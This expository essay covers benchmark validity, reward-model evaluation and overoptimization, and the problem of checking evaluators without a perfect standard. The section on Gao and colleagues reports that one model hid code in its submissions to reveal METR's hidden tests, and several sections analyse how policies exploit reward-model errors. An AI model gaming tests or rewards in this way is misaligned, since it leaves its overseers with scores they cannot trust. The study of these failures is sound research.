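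The evidence for generalization is good. The evaluation set has roughly 100 pictures per class, and resampling them barely changes the scores. The main worry is that the pictures are not independent of the models, because researchers spent years adapting their models to results on them. Recht and colleagues built a new test set to check this. Scores were 11% to 14% lower on the new set, but newer, more accurate models had smaller drops. Fitting models too closely to the old pictures should not produce drops that shrink over the years, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drops to subtle differences in how the two sets of pictures were collected.

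Model rankings on a benchmark carry over to other datasets, but scores do not. Kornblith and colleagues evaluated 16 models trained on ImageNet on other image-classification tasks and found that they ranked in almost exactly the same order. Scores, however, drop a lot even on similar datasets, and small corruptions of an image can make them drop sharply.

Conceptualization is plausible within limits. The 1,000 classes cover a wide range of things, though the organisers added 90 breeds of dog to make the contest harder. The metric is odder, because a model gets five guesses per picture and scores if one of them matches the single stored label. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model gets full marks if it guesses that breed, a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan, but nothing if it guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, even though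 all five of those are plausible for a dog sitting in a street.

They conclude that a higher rank on ImageNet is decent evidence of a better image classifier, but that ImageNet scores don't establish how often a model misclassifies images in general. So researchers were entitled to say that image classification had improved, but not that models had become eight times as accurate, as the fall in error rate from 28.2% to 3.57% suggests if read literally.

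### How benchmark papers argue for validity

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing to find out what benchmark developers normally do. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers, mostly published from 2018 to 2024, to 2,189. The language model GPT‑4o mini then screened out clearly irrelevant papers, leaving 522. Finally, 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, recording what each one claimed to measure and how.

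Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from data that were easy to get. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid for its purpose.

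These figures describe only what papers report. A benchmark can measure its construct well even if its developers never argue that it does, and a written justification can be worthless. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers and reached only moderate agreement (an average chance-corrected score of 0.52), so small differences between the percentages don't mean much. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which feature prominently in product launches. Still, 16% is low enough that the field probably doesn't routinely test differences for significance.

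Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for benchmark developers. Developers should define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that, choose questions that represent the whole range of tasks, and acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse. They should check whether models have already seen the questions, and keep some questions secret. They should also compare models with proper statistics, study the models' errors, and explain why the benchmark is valid evidence for what they claim.

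The choice of questions can limit what a benchmark score shows about a model's ability. AIME, for example, is an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models. To separate the ability a benchmark is meant to measure from the other skills it requires, Bean and colleagues suggest measuring those other skills directly. If a benchmark demands a strict answer format, for instance, its developers can test whether models can produce that format on trivial questions.

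Bean and colleagues apply this to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics word problems. Its developers say the problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so two models could differ in score because one reads better. The problems also require arithmetic, and the developers gave their own model a calculator, which other people's models may not have. Models did noticeably worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because some had been trained on the originals. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid measure of performance on school mathematics problems, but that extending this claim to "logical reasoning" requires more justification.

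### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Abilities like reasoning are particularly hard to conceptualize because nobody can list the tasks that make them up. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore add two conditions for claims about such abilities. There must be a theory of the ability and how it relates to other abilities, and the test must sample the behaviours that the theory connects with the ability. They admit that these conditions are hard to meet, since it is unclear whether what happens inside a language model is comparable to human thinking at all.

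Even without a full theory, researchers can look at how benchmark scores correlate. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses mathematics as an example. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, which is *convergent* evidence. The two should also correlate more strongly with each other than with, say, a history quiz, which is *discriminant* evidence. If all three tests correlate with each other at 0.8, there is no reason to infer a separate mathematical ability, because the scores could all reflect a general tendency to do well on benchmarks.

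Researchers usually do this for many benchmarks at once with a *latent factor model*,

$$x=Lf+e.$$

For each language model, $x$ is the list of its benchmark scores and $f$ is a shorter list of unobserved *factors*, the candidate abilities. The *loadings* $L$ are a table of numbers showing how strongly each factor affects each benchmark, and $e$ is whatever is specific to a single benchmark, such as a confusing instruction. A computer finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations between benchmark scores. If a factor really is mathematical ability, its loadings should be high for the mathematics benchmarks and lower for the history quiz.

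The method can go wrong if, for example, children aged 5 to 15 take a spelling test, an arithmetic test and a 100-metre race. Older children do better at all three, so the results correlate, and a factor model will find one strong factor behind them. That factor is mostly age, so it would be a mistake to call it "general ability" and look for the part of the brain responsible.

Kearns suspected that model size plays the role of age for language models, because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Earlier researchers had fitted factor models to benchmark scores and found a dominant factor, which one team named "Artificial General Ability". Kearns used scores from 4,395 openly available language models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions on topics such as sarcasm, dates and logical deduction. An ordinary five-factor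 model fitted to these scores again produced a dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the factors explained and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. A curve based only on the number of parameters predicted 47% of the variation in this factor, although the factor model had no information about size.

Kearns then fitted a different statistical model, in which size affects the abilities and the abilities affect the scores along an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. The first had high loadings on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks like sarcasm and causal judgement, and the third on keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor was a proxy for size.

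That is probably too strong. The S-shaped curve without the size term gives almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor seems to have split because of the curve, not the size term. One of the new factors is also more closely related to size than the old one was, at 55%. Size also leaves a lot unexplained. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and still 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted. When Kearns used the other 18 tasks to predict the best models' scores on a held-out task, the average squared error was 1.16, against 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. An older method that also uses the other tasks had an error of 1.47, but the difference from 1.16 was not statistically significant.

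Size still accounts for a substantial part of the "general ability" in these data, and a high correlation between benchmarks is weak evidence that they measure a particular skill. If B is just a larger model than A, it will probably score higher on the company's bug reports, a mathematics benchmark and a history quiz. The company could then say that B is better overall, but the higher score on bug reports would not be evidence that B had improved at programming in particular.

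### The case for benchmarks despite their faults

These conditions may seem too demanding, since hardly any benchmark meets them in full and yet the field has made progress by chasing benchmark scores. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes this argument in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He accepts nearly all of the critics' objections, including that researchers fit their models to the test sets and that results often fail to transfer to the real world. Machine learning researchers even put test data on the internet, when statisticians would have kept them secret. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and thinks the interesting question is why they worked.

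His answer is that rankings carry over to new data even though scores don't. CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny, blurry pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, appears in more than 15,000 papers. Popular models rank in largely the same order on it as on ImageNet, and ImageNet rankings transfer well to many other collections. The hardest test was ImageNot, a collection of noisy pictures from the web that Salaudeen and Hardt designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible in everything but size. They trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

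If this is right, much of the usual criticism doesn't apply to comparisons between methods. Someone who only wants to know which of two methods is better doesn't need an agreed definition of image classification, perfect labels or a representative sample of the world's pictures. But the benchmark's faults must affect both methods about equally, or at least the difference in their effects must be smaller than the gap between the two scores. AlexNet's 11-point lead was large enough to allow for quite a lot of unequal error. Benchmarks can also produce results that experts don't welcome. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), DARPA's first speech-transcription benchmark showed in 1987 that the leading AI systems couldn't beat statistical methods that people thought of as dumb.

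The argument from progress is weaker, because data and computing power also grew enormously over the same period and nobody knows how the field would have developed without benchmarks. Hardt himself describes the argument as hindsight. The replication of rankings is much better evidence, because the order of the models on ImageNot could easily have come out differently.

But rankings replicate only when the gaps between models are large enough. In a 2017 contest that Freiesleben and Zezulka also examine, 160 teams tried to predict how teenagers' lives were going from survey data on about 4,200 families. All did poorly, and their scores were close together. When researchers resampled the test data for school grades, the original winner lost more than half the time. When many models score similarly, the leader may not stay ahead even on a new sample from the same population, let alone on a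 new benchmark.

### Rankings of language models

Within each comparison, the image classifiers in these studies also learned from the same pictures. On ImageNot, every design got the same training data, so only the design could explain a difference. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests made for humans, accepts Hardt's evidence with the restriction that rankings are stable only if all the models learned from the same data.

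Today's language models don't meet that condition. Each developer trains on its own mixture of web pages and other text, often without disclosing it, and some mixtures contain far more material that resembles a given benchmark. Hardt regards this as a serious threat to rankings, since a worse model may score higher because it trained on more of this material. This can happen even if no test questions leak. A developer who adds thousands of exam-style questions to the training data will raise the model's score on exam-style benchmarks, perhaps with little effect on anything else.

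*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways, even when they test similar skills. It proposes giving every model the same practice on relevant examples before testing it, after which the rankings agree better. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B scores 70% as released, but after the same practice A scores 80% and B scores 75%. B's original lead then came entirely from better preparation, and A has more potential for this kind of task.

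Whether that makes A the better model depends on the claim. A company that will train the model further on its own code should prefer A. A company that will use the model without further training, on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark, has no reason to care that B's skill came from practice, provided B hasn't just memorised answers. The remedy also requires training the models, which outsiders often aren't permitted to do with the leading commercial ones.

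However, there is some evidence that results on some benchmarks carry a good deal of information about rankings on others, even among models with different training data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that fills in a language model's missing benchmark scores from the scores it already has. On the typical benchmark, the completed scores put two models in the right order for 88.0% of pairs at least two points apart and 92.1% of pairs at least five points apart.

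But those figures include pairs of models that are 30 or 40 points apart, such as a small old model and a large new one, which almost any method would order correctly. The success rate is presumably below 88% for pairs only two to five points apart, and launch announcements are often about gaps of that size. Kearns's results also suggest caution, because if one general tendency to do well affects most benchmarks, it will make rankings predictable without showing that any benchmark measures the specific skill in its title. Preparing a model for all the popular benchmarks at once would also make its rank look consistent.

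Combining many benchmarks into one ranking creates another problem, which Hardt traces to voting theory. Suppose A beats B on two tasks and loses on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but beat A, though not B, on the third. A drops to fourth place on that task and its average rank becomes 2, while B's stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither model has changed. Averaging the raw scores avoids this but gives the most weight to the benchmark with the widest spread of scores. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems article reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top contenders, and Hardt accepts that the stability of the ImageNet years doesn't extend to these benchmarks.

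His defence of benchmarks therefore works best inside a single laboratory. If the company's only change from A to B is a new way of searching the codebase, both versions have the same training data. The company is then in much the same position as the ImageNet researchers, and a clear lead on one decent benchmark would be good evidence that B will also lead on similar ones. If B instead had three extra months of practice on bug reports from public projects, a lead on a benchmark made of such reports would be weaker evidence. The company would learn more from bugs that appeared after B's training ended, in the kinds of program its customers write.

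## Learned rewards and what optimization does to them

Fresh bug reports are a good test of model B because nothing in B's training depended on them. But if the company trains B on a reward, the reward's mistakes influence which patches B writes next, and the reward then scores those patches too. Any evaluator can cause this problem when it supplies the reward. Researchers have mostly studied it in reward models, which learn unwritten criteria from people's choices.

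### Fitting a reward model to preferences

Suppose engineers look at 10,000 pairs of patches, each pair for the same bug report, and mark the patch they prefer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe the usual way to turn such choices into a score in *RewardBench 2*. It assumes that each output $y$ for a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of someone preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

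$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, from 1952. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points makes it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average of

$$\log\left(1+e^{\,r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})-r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

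as small as possible over the engineers' pairs. The penalty is 0.13 when the chosen patch is two points ahead and 2.13 when it is two points behind. Because only differences matter, adding five points to every score would change nothing.

The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs, the share of new pairs in which it scores the preferred output higher. This is a sensible first test because it needs no further training, anyone can repeat it, and a reward model that fails it has clearly not learned the preferences. RewardBench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, uses pairs, so guessing scores 50%. Its successor by Malik and colleagues has 1,865 prompts, most of which require the reward model to pick the one good answer out of four, where guessing scores 25%. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

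Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks a fixed set of outputs. The company wants to use the reward model to find new outputs with very high scores, which is a different task.

### Choosing the best of sixteen

The simplest way to use a reward model doesn't involve training at all. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model generates $n$ outputs for a prompt, and the company keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose the learned reward is

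$$r=r^*+z,$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and $z$ is an error unrelated to it. Let both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so that an output picked at random averages zero on each.

The variance of $r$ is then 2 and its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning output scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. Because $r^*$ and $z$ contribute equally to the variation in $r$, on average half of that score, 1.25, is true reward and the other half is error. If the company grades the result with $r$, the gain looks twice as large as it is.

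More generally, the true share of the measured gain is $\mathrm{Var}(r^*)/(\mathrm{Var}(r^*)+\mathrm{Var}(z))$, a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A worse reward model makes results look better when they are graded by its own score. With a perfect reward model, the measured gain from best-of-16 would be 1.77, all of it real. With the one above, the measured gain is 2.5 and the true gain is 1.25. If the error variance were 3, the measured gain would be 3.5 and the true gain 0.88.

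Ordinary checks wouldn't reveal this. The errors average zero over random outputs, so an engineer who tested the reward model on a random sample would find no bias. Selection introduces the bias, because outputs whose errors raise their scores are chosen more often. Accuracy on pairs would be 75%, which doesn't directly measure the doubling. Running best-of-16 on more prompts would only estimate the figure of 2.5 more precisely.

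This is a mild case of *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It is mild because selecting with the reward model still gives better outputs than selecting at random, and choosing from more candidates always helps. With 1,000 outputs per prompt, the true reward of the selected output rises to about 2.3.

### Rare and systematic errors

That last result depends on the errors being normally distributed. A reward model could instead score every output exactly right except for the one in 1,000 that contains some odd phrase, which gets 10 extra points whatever its quality. This model would be right on 99.9% of held-out pairs, and a benchmark of 2,000 pairs would show about two mistakes. The table gives the average true reward of the output each reward model selects.

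| Outputs to choose from | Normal errors (75% accurate on pairs) | Rare large errors (99.9% accurate on pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.37 |

The more accurate reward model is better until there are enough candidates that one is likely to contain the odd phrase. With 1,000 candidates, at least one contains it 63% of the time, and that output gets the highest score even if it is mediocre. The average score from the reward model would be 7.7.

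The same thing happens with *heavy-tailed* errors, where extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If large errors are far more common than outstanding outputs, a very high score probably comes from a large error. Optimizing for a higher score can then produce outputs that are hardly better than average. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that errors are either normally distributed or confined to a narrow range, so it doesn't cover this case.

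Errors can also depend on the output itself. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. Longer answers may always have been better in the preference data, so the reward model learned that longer is better at any length, and optimization then produces answers so long that this is no longer true. Or informative answers may just have tended to be longer, so length correlates with quality in the data, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.

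Training makes such errors worse than selection does. In best-of-n, the odd phrase still appears in one output in 1,000. A model in training gets its highest rewards when it uses the phrase, so it learns to use it more often. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. If training includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy $\pi_0$, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

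where a larger $\beta$ means harder optimization. With $\beta=1$, ten extra points multiply an output's relative probability by about 22,000. The share of outputs with the phrase would go from 0.1% to 96%.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that judging a reward by the policy it produces amounts to a prediction problem with exponential weights. Errors on high-scoring outputs count far more than errors on ordinary ones, whereas a pairwise benchmark counts all errors equally.

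### Measuring overoptimization

Before 2022, people had often seen training on a reward model make outputs worse, but they had rarely measured the effect carefully because each measurement needs many human labels. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the proxy's score and the true reward.

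The true score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. To describe the curves, they measured how far the policy had moved using *KL divergence*. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. For best-of-n it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or 1.8 for $n=16$ and 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward $R$ closely followed

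$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

with separately fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in the previous formula.) Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the true reward rises at first and $\beta$ is how fast the reward model's errors catch up. The first formula peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at $\alpha/\beta$, so going twice as far as the peak loses the entire gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, so it had a real chance to fail.

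Larger proxies and more preference data both led to higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were little better than chance whatever their size. Independent noise like the $z$ above can slow the rise in true score but can't make it fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If so, retraining the reward model on fresh labels as the policy changes should help. Under some simplifying assumptions, they calculate that splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds with fresh labels adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final true reward but doesn't reduce the shortfall caused by noise.

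A penalty on KL divergence kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the true reward was no higher than without the penalty, so the effect was like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

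Overoptimization can occur even without a reward model. Some methods train the policy directly on preference pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting for length during training didn't eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

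The main weakness of Gao and colleagues' experiment is that it used another reward model as the ground truth. The proxies learned to imitate a similar model, which is probably easier than learning what people want, and the experiment can't detect cases where people's labels differ from what they intend. The policies were also too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and the researchers advise caution in extrapolating to models that can. Current models can do things of this kind. For example, GPT‑5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal METR's hidden tests.

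### Equal accuracy, different policies

Companies could still rely on held-out accuracy if overoptimization were the same for all reward models with equal accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They built ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the truth and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs.

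For every combination, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench material and optimized a policy against it. They scored the result as

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimized on the proxy and $\pi^*$ is one optimized on the truth itself. If optimizing on the truth raises the true reward by 2 points and optimizing on the proxy raises it by 1.5, the result is 0.75.

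The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems a bit harsh, since a correlation of that size is useful for ruling out bad reward models. But proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies, so accuracy is a poor guide to choosing between two decent ones. As optimization continued, the true score hardly fell under any proxy when one reward model served as the truth, but it fell under nearly all of them when another did, even at similar accuracy.

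The choice of pairs in the test also mattered. For best-of-n, the most informative pairs contrasted a middling answer with a poor one. For PPO, the most informative pairs contrasted a good answer with a middling one, probably because PPO optimizes the policy further and its outputs end up near the top of the range. Comparing five answers per prompt instead of two slightly improved the predictions.

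Surprisingly, taking the test answers from the policy that would be optimized didn't consistently help. The way Wen and colleagues made their reward models may explain this. All ten had the same starting point and, apart from flipped labels, the same training examples, so they had less opportunity to differ in how well they handled a particular policy's outputs. In later experiments with more varied reward models, the source of the answers mattered a great deal.

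### Reward variance

Held-out accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose a reward model gives terrible patches 0 and excellent ones 1, but the four patches that the current policy writes get 0.501, 0.500, 0.499 and 0.498. The ranking may be perfect. In the training step described in the first section, however, the weight $\Psi$ on each patch is its reward minus the average, so all four weights are close to zero and the policy barely changes. (Some methods rescale the rewards within each group, which would fix this particular example.)

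*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even an accurate reward model trains a policy slowly if its *reward variance* is low. Reward variance is the variance of the reward over the outputs that the policy is likely to produce for a prompt. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousandth as large, this minimum time is ten times as long.

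To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and treated an existing reward model's scores as the truth. They also trained five reward models, varying the share of prompts paired with the policy's own outputs from 0% to 100%. The remaining prompts were paired with answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They then made an artificial reward model that ranks every pair correctly but gives the outputs very similar scores. The table shows the artificial model and three of the five trained ones.

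| Prompts with the policy's own outputs | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial, perfect ranking | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The artificial reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. Training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did for the first couple of passes through the data. This advantage disappeared with enough training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under an imperfect reward and could then fall.

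The company could easily choose the wrong reward model based on the last column. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback answers scores 13 points higher there than the one trained only on the policy's outputs, but 7 points lower on the outputs that training uses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern gave poor results and tended to cause overoptimization.

After one pass through the data, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only six reward models and one was the artificial case, designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. The experiment is stronger evidence that accuracy alone isn't enough than it is for any particular correlation.

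Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may be a bad choice for another. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, on several policies. Which one raised the true reward most depended on the policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward didn't rise to match.

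### Selection, training and shared lineage

Best-of-n only uses the ranking, so reward variance doesn't matter there and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Benchmarks of accuracy should therefore predict best-of-n results better than training results. Malik and colleagues found this in a much larger collection of reward models. (An earlier benchmark from 2024, PPE, had also compared reward-model scores with the results of training on them.)

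One language model wrote 16 answers to each question in seven test sets, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answers it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get, but this is still good evidence that the benchmark can help people choose a reward model for selecting answers.

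They then used 17 of the reward models to train a policy with PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, while an existing model trained directly on the same preference data scored 60.3. Among reward models suited to the policy, those with very low scores on the reward-model benchmark gave worse results, but those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored about 60.3 on the nine tests.

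Other reward models did far worse than expected from their benchmark scores because they came from a different *lineage* than the policy. The policy was an early version of Tulu 3, and the mismatched reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct. Both descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training, yet some of the highest-scoring reward models on the benchmark hardly improved the policy. Results also dropped when the prompts used to train the reward model differed from those used to train the policy.

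Malik and colleagues recommend applying a leading reward model's recipe to one's own model rather than downloading the reward model. Other benchmarks they checked had the same limitation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to individual users, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. That may well be true for personalised answers, but the dependence on the policy that Razin and colleagues proved still applies.

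### How much optimization the data support

More preference data makes a reward model safer to optimize, but perhaps not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They assume that the true rewards of different outputs are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy moves by a KL divergence of at most $K$ and the preference data contain $M$ comparisons, the gain in true reward can't exceed

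$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is fairly simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs, and the data contain no information about the rest. The best the policy can do is pick the best relevant output among those $2M$, and the highest of $N$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this limit, and in practice it risks overoptimization.

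Their experiment updates Gao and colleagues' design, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and applied best-of-$n$ to 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192 outputs per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward at any $n$. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and one based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. A straight line in $M$ explained only 57%. Returns diminish steeply under either curve, and going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by just 40%.

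The limit comes from an idealised model in which data about one output give no information about similar ones, and Aouad and colleagues haven't tested it with human preferences or by actually training a policy. Reaching their peaks also requires stopping at the right $n$, which they could find because they had the true reward for every output. A company that only has the proxy would see the proxy score keep rising past the peak.

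### What validating a reward requires

If the company validates a benchmark on outputs like those of A and B, it can rely on that validation until the models or tasks change. Training on a reward is meant to change the model, so a similar check of the reward model on A's patches stops being valid as training goes on. The company needs evidence about the patches that B will write after training, especially those that the reward model scores highest.

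Engineers can get some of this evidence in advance by having the current model write 1,000 patches for each of several bugs and testing the highest-reward patch for each bug, rather than testing random patches. In the earlier example with the odd phrase, a random sample of 100 outputs would miss the phrase about 90% of the time, but 63% of the highest-reward outputs would contain it. This preview is only partial because training can lead to outputs that the current model would almost never write.

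*CriticHack* (2026) tested a reward model that judges robots' actions from images, and found that the overall metrics hid poor performance on the subset that optimization amplifies. The company should therefore report the reward model's accuracy separately for the outputs it scores highest.

The other evidence has to come from training itself. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model on questions with known answers. The reward was an AI judge's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers had calibrated the judge on answers from four other models and then left it unchanged. For all 25,600 answers in each training run, they compared the reward with the answer key, which the judge never saw. The average reward never exceeded the true accuracy. The answers got longer, but the reward didn't rise with length.

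So overoptimization isn't inevitable, at least with a small model and a fairly short run, and a reward can remain accurate on outputs it wasn't calibrated on. The result is convincing because the researchers checked the reward on the policy's own outputs throughout training. A company without an answer key could run a similar check by having engineers regularly test a random sample of patches. If the reward keeps rising but the share of working patches doesn't, it's time to stop training or collect new preference data. The tests would also show whether progress is slow because the reward model scores working and broken patches too similarly.

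The evaluator that decides whether a model improved has to be independent of the reward. To compare four reward models, *EnGRICH* (2026) trained one policy with each, keeping the starting point, prompts and settings the same so that only the reward model differed. It then graded all four policies with evaluators that were not used in training.

An independent evaluator needn't be more accurate than the reward. Suppose a second reward model has errors $z'$ with the same variance as $z$, and the correlation between the two is $\rho$. On the outputs that won best-of-16, it would report an average gain of

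$$1.25\,(1+\rho).$$

If the errors are unrelated, the second evaluator's average score is 1.25, which is correct even though this evaluator is as noisy as the reward model that made the selection. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the average is about 1.9, and if $\rho$ is 1, it is the original 2.5. A second reward model trained on the same preferences is likely to share many of the first one's errors, so a different name or developer doesn't guarantee independence. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that policies and evaluators that both keep changing may adapt to each other while performance by independent criteria stagnates or declines.

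An evaluator can also lose its independence through repeated use. Suppose the company saves 20 versions of B during training, has engineers test a sample of patches from each, and releases the version with the best result. This is best-of-20 selection using the company's final evaluator. If all 20 versions are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the best result will be about 5.6 points too high on average. The company can choose a version this way, but it should measure that version's improvement over A on a fresh set of bugs.

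## How an evaluator can be checked without a perfect standard

Engineers who test B's patches on fresh bugs also make mistakes, such as reproducing a fault incorrectly or passing a patch that only works on their own machines. The company could compare their verdicts with crash reports from customers, but customers don't report every crash. A *reference standard*, meaning the labels or outcomes someone uses to check an evaluator, also has errors, and finding them requires another standard.

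Using the engineers as the final check assumes that they are better than the judge. But if "better" means that they give the right verdict more often, the company seems to need the right verdicts before it can say so. The sociologist Harry Collins called the same difficulty in physics the *experimenters' regress*. Physicists need a good instrument to get the correct result, but they need to know the correct result to tell whether the instrument is good.

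### The dispute over gravitational waves

Collins's main example is Joseph Weber, a physicist who built a detector for gravitational waves. General relativity predicts these waves, but they are extremely weak. Weber isolated a large aluminium bar from its surroundings and attached crystals that turned its vibrations into electrical signals. In 1969 he claimed to have detected about seven peaks a day. Other physicists were sceptical, because a universe producing that much radiation would soon burn itself up.

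Feiten recounts in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that six other experiments found no gravitational waves. This counted against Weber only if those detectors could have picked up the waves. Weber criticised all six experiments, and his own critics found fault with five of them. Nobody had a known gravitational wave to test the detectors on.

Collins interviewed the scientists and found that they judged each other's experiments partly by reputation, university size and nationality. He inferred that no scientific criteria could have settled the matter. Feiten points out that this doesn't follow, since people can use bad criteria even when good ones exist.

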